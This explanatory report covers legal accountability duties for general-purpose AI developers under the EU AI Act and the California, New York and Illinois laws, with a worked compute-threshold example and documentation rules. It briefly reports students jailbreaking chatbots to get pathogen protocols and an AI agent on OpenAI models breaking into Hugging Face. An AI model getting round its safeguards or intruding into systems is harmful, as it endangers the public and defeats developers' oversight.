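# Accountability requirements for developers of general-purpose AI: what the rules ask for and where they are heading

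## From voluntary promises to enforceable duties

Accountability requirements for developers of general-purpose AI are legal duties on the companies that train large AI models and make them available. Developers must document their models, publish an account of how they handle severe risks, and report certain incidents to a government office. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. In Europe and the United States, almost all of this was voluntary until August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to bind developers. California followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in January 2027.

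### Why the rules reach the developer

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The model behind a chatbot may also draft contracts, sort job applications and write software. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the AI Act's legal definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of other systems, however the company markets it. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. American writers often call general-purpose models foundation models. They call the most capable ones "frontier models", a term that the US state laws define precisely, based on the amount of computation used in training.

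According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, EU lawmakers first built the AI Act around systems in particular contexts of use. They added a parallel regime for models only when ChatGPT and similar tools appeared midway through the legislative process. The rules for systems remain in the Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists outright bans on practices such as social scoring, and stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as marking exams, scoring credit and sorting CVs.

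Rules of that kind work well when one company builds a product for one purpose. They work less well for a small firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model. The firm did not choose the training data and may not know which tests the model passed or failed. Only the developer can supply this information. *Recital 101* in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's website, gives the lawmakers' reason: companies further down the chain need a good understanding of the model, both to build with it and to meet their own legal duties.

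Some dangers are also not tied to any particular use of AI. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students bypassed the safeguards of several chatbots and within an hour had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with protocols for making them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) of the California legislature cited the exercise in its analysis of the state's frontier AI bill. Producing a virus takes much more than a protocol, but rules about hiring or credit would not address this risk at all. They also would not cover a model that a company's own staff use for months before any customer sees it.

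The EU's rules for high-risk AI and for general-purpose models now run on separate timetables. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the proposal did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### What accountability means

A developer is accountable, in the sense used here, when it is settled who must answer, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is false, late or missing. Even a detailed and sincere promise can leave some of these points open. A safety policy that a company publishes for itself makes clear who is promising what, but it gives no outside body a right to an explanation, and the company risks only its reputation if it rewrites the policy.

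Under the AI Act, the provider (the EU's word for the developer) answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, for its documentation, its copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models also answer for how they handle systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Providers that fall short can be fined. In California, the largest developers answer to the public, the state's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general, chiefly for whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, and they too can be fined.

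### Pledges and a veto

The frameworks began as company policy. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In all three, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, jointly pledging to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments set no penalty, and no authority was responsible for checking compliance.

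A California bill of the same year, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have filled both gaps. According to the Assembly Committee's account, before training a very large model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. An independent auditor would have checked compliance against standards from a new state Board of Frontier Models. Penalties for actual harm or imminent danger would have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence.

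Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by cost and size, so smaller, specialised models that were "equally or even more dangerous" might escape regulation while the public felt falsely secure. He also said that it ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Wiener complained in a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two objections are consistent if one believes that the law should regulate how a system is used rather than who develops it. But a year later Newsom signed a law that selects models by the same threshold of training computation, which suggests that he cared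 more about what developers had to do than about which developers the bill covered.

Newsom and Wiener agreed that California needed to act. Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before doing so. Wiener complained that, in the meantime, the veto left the public with only voluntary commitments, which "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### The evidence dilemma

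The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the problem behind this quarrel the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about their effects. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may write rules that are useless or harmful and hard to remove. If it waits for strong evidence, capabilities may jump and cause harm before any protection is in place.

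The dilemma applies more to some risks than to others. Fraud with cloned voices, biased outputs and privacy violations have already happened, and legislators can respond to them as they would to any other harm. Evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of human control over AI was still partial in early 2025. Some experts thought such harms were decades away, and others thought they could come within months. SB 1047 targeted these risks, so its supporters could not cite past disasters and its opponents could not show that the danger was remote.

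After the veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. To address the dilemma, it recommended widening what counts as evidence to include modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. It also favoured policies that produce evidence, so that later decisions can rest on more of it than the first ones did.

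Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state should rely on their expertise, but it should also be able to check their claims through published risk information, outside evaluators, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. The case for verification rested largely on history, including tobacco companies that suppressed research on their products and oil companies that had internal documents on climate risk that the public lacked. The researchers said they were not attributing the same motives to AI developers. They noted that many developers had published safety frameworks, but said only time would tell whether real accountability would match the declarations.

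Events during the writing supported the argument for acting quickly. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need a stricter tier of safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. By May it had applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google and OpenAI published similar warnings about cyberattacks and biological threats. All of this evidence came from documents the companies had chosen to publish, and no law in California required them to keep doing so.

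### Disclosure first

California's second attempt, SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when it is released. It also creates a channel for reporting serious incidents and protects certain employees who raise concerns. The law has no shutdown requirement, no state board and no ban on releasing a dangerous model, and it sets no standard for how good the framework has to be. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that a company can choose its own methods but must then keep to them.

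Requiring disclosure is a direct response to the evidence dilemma. A statute that named particular tests or safeguards in 2025 might have required methods that were obsolete by 2027. A duty to disclose goes out of date more slowly, because each developer updates the content as methods improve, and regulators learn what developers do. The duty also makes the old promises binding. A company could once drop a sentence from its safety framework without explanation, but it must now follow what the framework says and, when it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a means of generating evidence for later policy. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this description reflects how the designers of the approach understand it.

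The legislature also weakened the law to meet opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee, it dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the requirement to publish risk assessments for models in internal use, which now go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. It also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that cause harm. Several of these changes are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. Near misses also provide evidence about risks, and Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that the higher bar for reporting might hamper governments in dealing with future harms. Audits are the most direct form of the verification that the California Report had recommended, and without them the state relies more on employees and outside researchers to notice when a company's account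 is wrong.

The EU required more than disclosure from the beginning. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as document them. Shortly before that date, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, and guidelines on which companies the duties cover. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the dates for both the duties and these documents. The EU was cautious about timing, and the Commission had no power to enforce any of the new duties for the first year.

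| Instrument | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Voluntary | May 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Published 10 July 2025 |
| EU guidelines on the scope of developers' duties | Guidance | Published 18 July 2025 |
| EU AI Act: duties on developers | Binding | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
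| EU AI Act: Commission's power to enforce those duties | Binding | 2 August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: state filing and whistleblower duties | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Act: safety framework and audit duties | Binding | 1 January 2028 |

### Other states follow, and the EU gains its powers

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She objected that the text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But a new office in the state's Department of Financial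 Services can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act. He said Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, Illinois Times, 2026). The act also requires independent audits of frontier developers, a requirement California had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require these audits, and DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the audit provisions do not take effect until January 2028.

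The law firm Skadden describes the three state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, since a developer of advanced models will operate in all three states anyway. The second description seems more accurate for the core duties, because a developer that has written a framework for California has done much of the work for the other two states. New York's rulemaking and the Illinois audits could still make the three laws diverge.

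In Europe, the year without enforcement ended on 2 August 2026, days after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Most large developers had signed the Code of Practice by then. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories and reports that Meta had not signed. Meta must still meet the duties, because they come from the Act and the Code is only one way to show compliance.

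The Commission has still signalled continuity. On its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where talks are not enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged Brussels to use those powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years".

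## Working out which laws apply to a developer and its models

The EU and the American states sort models mainly by how much computation went into training them. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25. A developer needs to estimate its training computation and know whether the model has reached the EU market to tell which duties it has. For the American laws, it also needs to know its revenue for the previous year.

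### The European tests

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, which nobody can measure directly. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says that much computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still lack generality if, say, it only transcribes speech, and a model below it may qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

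The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply for distribution or use in the EU, whether or not customers pay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists downloads, cloud services, access through a programming interface and integration into an app as ways of doing this. The same definition applies to companies based outside the EU. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

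The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as at 27 July 2026, still gives this threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that its model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold, because they have to reserve computing capacity for a large training run well in advance. The Commission expects them to make their estimate before the main run, known as pre-training, begins. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and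 colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, providers can be sufficiently certain about one to three weeks before that run. The AI Office then learns that a large model is coming, but little about its risks, because the model does not exist yet.

A provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It must show that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Pointing to safeguards does not normally help, because the European Commission reasons that they reduce a risk the model still presents. The extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, so the provider must comply while it waits for an answer.

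The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes a partial exemption for developers of open-source models. To qualify, a developer must make the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and usage information public, and the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Exempt developers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy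 and publish a summary of their training content, because published weights do not reveal what data the model was trained on.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models that the developer charges for. A licence that withholds one of the four rights, for example by forbidding commercial use, does not count as open source. The guidelines allow specific, safety-oriented restrictions on dangerous uses, although Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that they do not define which terms are acceptable.

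**Older models.** Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This deadline can also cover newer releases, because the European Commission treats every version that the same provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A model released under a new name in late 2026 may therefore have the 2027 deadline if its pre-training run also produced a model that was on the market in July 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the later deadline applies, since the Commission acknowledges that this may depend on unpublished details of the training.

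### The American tests

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's statute counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute covers developers once they start a training run that they intend to take past 10^26 FLOP.

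Under a second test, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, only these developers must publish a safety framework. A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has lighter duties, chiefly producing a basic report on each new model and reporting serious incidents.

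The revenue test spares small companies, but it does not count investment, so a start-up with several billion dollars of venture capital and no product on sale could train one of the world's most capable models and stay out of the heaviest tier. Unlike the EU's rules, California's law does not let a developer above the threshold argue that its model is harmless, or let an agency designate a dangerous model below it. It also has no exemption for open-source models. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. A pending California bill, AB 1, would lower the computing threshold.

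| Test | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| EU: modifier becomes provider | More than one-third of the original model's training FLOP | Provider's duties, limited to the modification |
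| US states: frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties of a frontier developer |
| US states: large frontier developer | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Heaviest duties, including a safety framework |

### A worked example

For a language model, developers usually estimate pre-training computation with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to produce its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters based on the right answer takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

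Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 180 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and 1.8 times its threshold for systemic risk, but less than a fifth of the American threshold. If the developer places this model on the EU market, it must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties, unless it can rebut the presumption. In California, New York and Illinois, the model does not make its developer a frontier developer, whatever the company's revenue. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 83 trillion tokens.

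For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which would put it below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the training time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 52 days to perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations. They would pass 10^25 on about the 29th day, but the two weeks for notification would have started earlier, when the developer knew that the run would pass 10^25.

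The guidelines let providers choose either method. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both so that regulators can compare them, but they note that the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest. An error of that size would change whether the example model crosses the threshold, since half of 1.8 × 10^25 is below it. A developer this close to a threshold should record its assumptions and consider notifying anyway.

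### When a fine-tune creates a new provider

Suppose a second company fine-tunes the example model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training computation, or 6 × 10^24 of the original 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning used one-ninth, so by this criterion the company does not become a provider.

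If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a substitute threshold applies. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fine-tune still falls below it. For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is one-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same fine-tune would be sixty times that amount.

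This creates an odd result for original models just under the systemic-risk line. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, while a company that has no way of knowing becomes a provider at about a ninetieth of that amount. Anyone planning a large fine-tune should therefore ask the original developer for the training compute figure first.

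The Commission's explanations differ in how firmly they state the rule. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third, which reads like a fixed limit. The Commission's service desk for the Act calls one-third an indicative criterion, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that the Commission will judge each case separately. Treating one-third as indicative fits the guidelines better and makes more sense technically, because a fine-tune far below one-third can remove a model's safeguards or give it new abilities. The example fine-tune took twenty times the computation that marks a model as general-purpose.

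A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but it expects more to do so as companies use more computation to modify models. It says its approach may change.

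Orrick identifies two gaps in the rule. The guidelines do not specify whether a company must add up a series of smaller modifications. Four fine-tunes of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would together exceed one-third of the example model's computation, though none would do so alone, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. The guidelines also do not specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modification falls below the one-third threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though the Act does not require the modifier to give the provider any information. The firm suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. This is hard for open-source models, because a developer that adds conditions to its licence may lose its exemption.

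If the original developer does the fine-tuning, the Commission counts it as further development of the same model, and the total training compute rises to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Where counting computation goes wrong

A count of training operations is useful only if it indicates what a model can do. Erben and colleagues report that it has become a weaker indicator, partly because developers now get much of their models' improvement from later stages of training.

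Reinforcement learning is the main example. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula above leaves this stage out because it counts passes over a fixed dataset, whereas much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts. California's statute explicitly includes reinforcement learning in the total, and the EU's count is also cumulative. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, but they found no standard method for counting it that works across different designs and ways of training. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, and no measure of training computation includes that.

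Synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model, causes a different problem. The EU's count includes the computation used to generate the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. But the European Commission does not require providers to add the computation used to train the model that generated it. This omission matters most for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes an early example, the language model DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher.

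The example model could serve as such a teacher. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing two trillion tokens of training data would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including these, would take another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although its abilities derive partly from a model well above that threshold. The Commission could still designate the student as posing systemic risk, but only if it knew about the model.

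The Act may not cover models that a company keeps to itself, because it excludes research models that have not reached the market. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, so it is open to argument whether the Act's safety duties applied to them. The Commission has narrowed this gap by interpreting internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A model that writes a company's customer software might meet that description, but one that only runs experiments for the next generation of models probably would not.

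American state law goes further here. Huxiu notes that California counts retraining toward the running total and that the Illinois act lists development among its triggers. It adds that the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, so the states regulate earlier stages only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, yearly audits.

A regulator must also be able to verify the declared numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report, protecting whistleblowers, and obtaining usage records from cloud companies. Usage records would be the most direct check, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer could split its training between several cloud companies or use its own data centre.

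### The case for keeping the thresholds, and what could replace them

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, made several of these objections in its 2024 paper *The Limits of Thresholds*. The paper warned that developers might game the thresholds instead of reducing risk, and that regulators might concentrate on models above the line that are no more dangerous than those below it. It also argued that the thresholds then in force missed present risks because hardly any existing model was large enough to meet them. That last objection has since weakened. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 line by the end of 2028, and the more pressing worry now is that the line captures too many.

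Supporters defend the thresholds as only a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes them as a trigger that picks out models for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluation. Training computation suits that purpose in several ways. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. Outsiders can check it, at least roughly, without seeing the model's design. And because computation is expensive, a high threshold leaves out most small companies and universities. Erben and colleagues conclude that every other measure does worse on these requirements. The Commission, too, calls computation an imperfect proxy but still uses it, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

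People who accept a compute threshold as a filter still disagree about where to set it. One reason to lower it over time is that more efficient methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Reasons to raise it are that a regulator with limited staff can examine only so many models, and that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that the rules would cover roughly the ten to twenty most advanced models. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, without a new law, but it had not done so as of the July 2026 text.

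Under the higher threshold, the example model would no longer be in the systemic-risk category. That seems right if the aim is to monitor frontier models, since other developers have gone well beyond 10^25, but wrong if the aim is to cover every model that could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, because a model keeps that ability when a rival builds a better one. Erben and colleagues say that the choice depends on the law's purpose and that science cannot settle it.

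A moving threshold would solve part of the problem. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at one-tenth the size of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep growing. But developers would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's training run could move the threshold.

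Other proposals would directly measure a model's abilities or its market reach. The Joint Research Centre published companion studies on both, and another on using changes in behaviour to recognise a modified model as new. Such tests fit the purpose of the law better, and a behavioural test would detect small but dangerous fine-tunes that the one-third rule misses. But they need a finished model, so they cannot replace a filter that works before training. The Act already combines the two approaches. Exceeding the computation threshold creates a presumption that the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. The American laws rely on the computation threshold alone and will need more frequent revision.

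### South Korea, China and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers companies that develop AI or build it into products, including foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users. These companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI, and label its output. "High-impact" uses, such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, carry further duties on risk management, explanation and human oversight.

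The Korean safety duties for the largest systems resemble the American and European ones. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The example model falls below this threshold, but its developer would still have to inform users and label output. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

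China has no computing threshold. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, so they don't cover a model used only internally, whatever its size. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, act on illegal content and handle complaints. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this means a company must register before launching a public chatbot.

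Since September 2025, separate Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. China's binding duties still mostly concern content and public services, so little of a developer's preparation for the European and American rules on catastrophic harm can be reused in a Chinese filing.

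The G7's Hiroshima Process reporting framework has no legal force. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a questionnaire for companies to describe how they follow the code. The questions cover risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and wider social benefits. Any developer may take part, with no minimum level of computation or revenue. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, in 2025. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them, and companies face no penalty for not answering.

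## Documenting a model for regulators, customers and the public

A developer whose model falls under these rules must describe it to three audiences. Regulators can demand the full technical documentation. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of facts. The public gets a summary of the training content in the EU and, in California, a report on each new frontier model.

### Who receives what

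Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, training data, computation and energy use. Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a description of how the system's software components fit together. Developers keep this documentation ready and give it to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

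Companies that build on a model should get basic information about it without having to ask. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what the developer must give them, including the model's intended tasks and its acceptable use policy. In the Transparency chapter of the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that have signed the Code also promise that if a customer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, they will supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

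For the public, the developer fills in an official template about the model's training content. It must publish the completed template on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market.

California's SB 53 instead requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer can put all this in its system card, the document that companies customarily publish with a new model. The report doesn't have to cover training data, but since January 2026 a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post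 a high-level summary of their training datasets.

Signatories of the EU Code update the technical documentation whenever the facts change, and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the public summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content.

### The Model Documentation Form

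The Code comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that combines the information for regulators and customers in one document. Tick boxes beside each field show who may see the answer. Signatories need not use the Form, but they must record all the information it requires.

| Fields | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Design, with parameters to two significant figures | Design, with a range for parameters | Type of architecture, with a range for parameters |
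| Training data | Types, sources, selection, curation and checks; size to two significant figures | The same, with size to one significant figure | Types, broad source categories and curation |
| Training computation | FLOP to two significant figures; time in days | Order of magnitude; a range for time | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used in training; computation for a sample task | The same | Nothing |
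| Intended use | Use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | The same | The same, plus hardware, software and integration needs |

The Form recommends about 20 words on the type of architecture and 100 on the main design choices. For the example model from the previous section, the AI Office would see a parameter count of 2.0 × 10^11, and everyone else would see the range "100B–500B". The developer also gives regulators up to about 600 words on how it trained the model and why it made its main choices.

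**Data.** The developer describes how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, how it looked for illegal or unsuitable material, and how it tried to detect bias. Customers learn how the developer cleaned the data but not how it checked for bias. The small firm building a CV-sorting tool would probably want to know about the bias checks first, and would have to use the 14-day procedure to find out.

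The AI Office receives the example model's total training compute, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its training time, 52 days on 10,000 chips. A national authority sees only "10^25" and "1–3 months". The compute figure it sees is too coarse to show whether a borderline model is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the Commission is responsible for classifying models.

**Energy.** If each chip drew one kilowatt, including cooling, the training run would have used about 12,500 megawatt-hours. The developer also reports the computation needed for a sample task of its choice. For the example model, generating 100,000 tokens would take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer that rents its computers may enter "N/A" for training energy if the cloud company withholds the necessary data, but it should say which data is missing.

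**Intended use.** The developer can list either the uses and kinds of system it intends the model for or the ones it forbids. A list of forbidden uses is easier to write, but customers learn less from it, because an unlisted use might be one the developer tested or one it never considered.

The Form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include them. A separate chapter of the Code covers evaluations of models with systemic risk. For other models, a careful developer should attach its results to the Form, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Developers that haven't signed the Code must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting the duty. The Form may change, because the Commission can amend both annexes by delegated act.

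### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the rightsholder has opted out. The AI Act requires every developer to have a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting those opt-outs.

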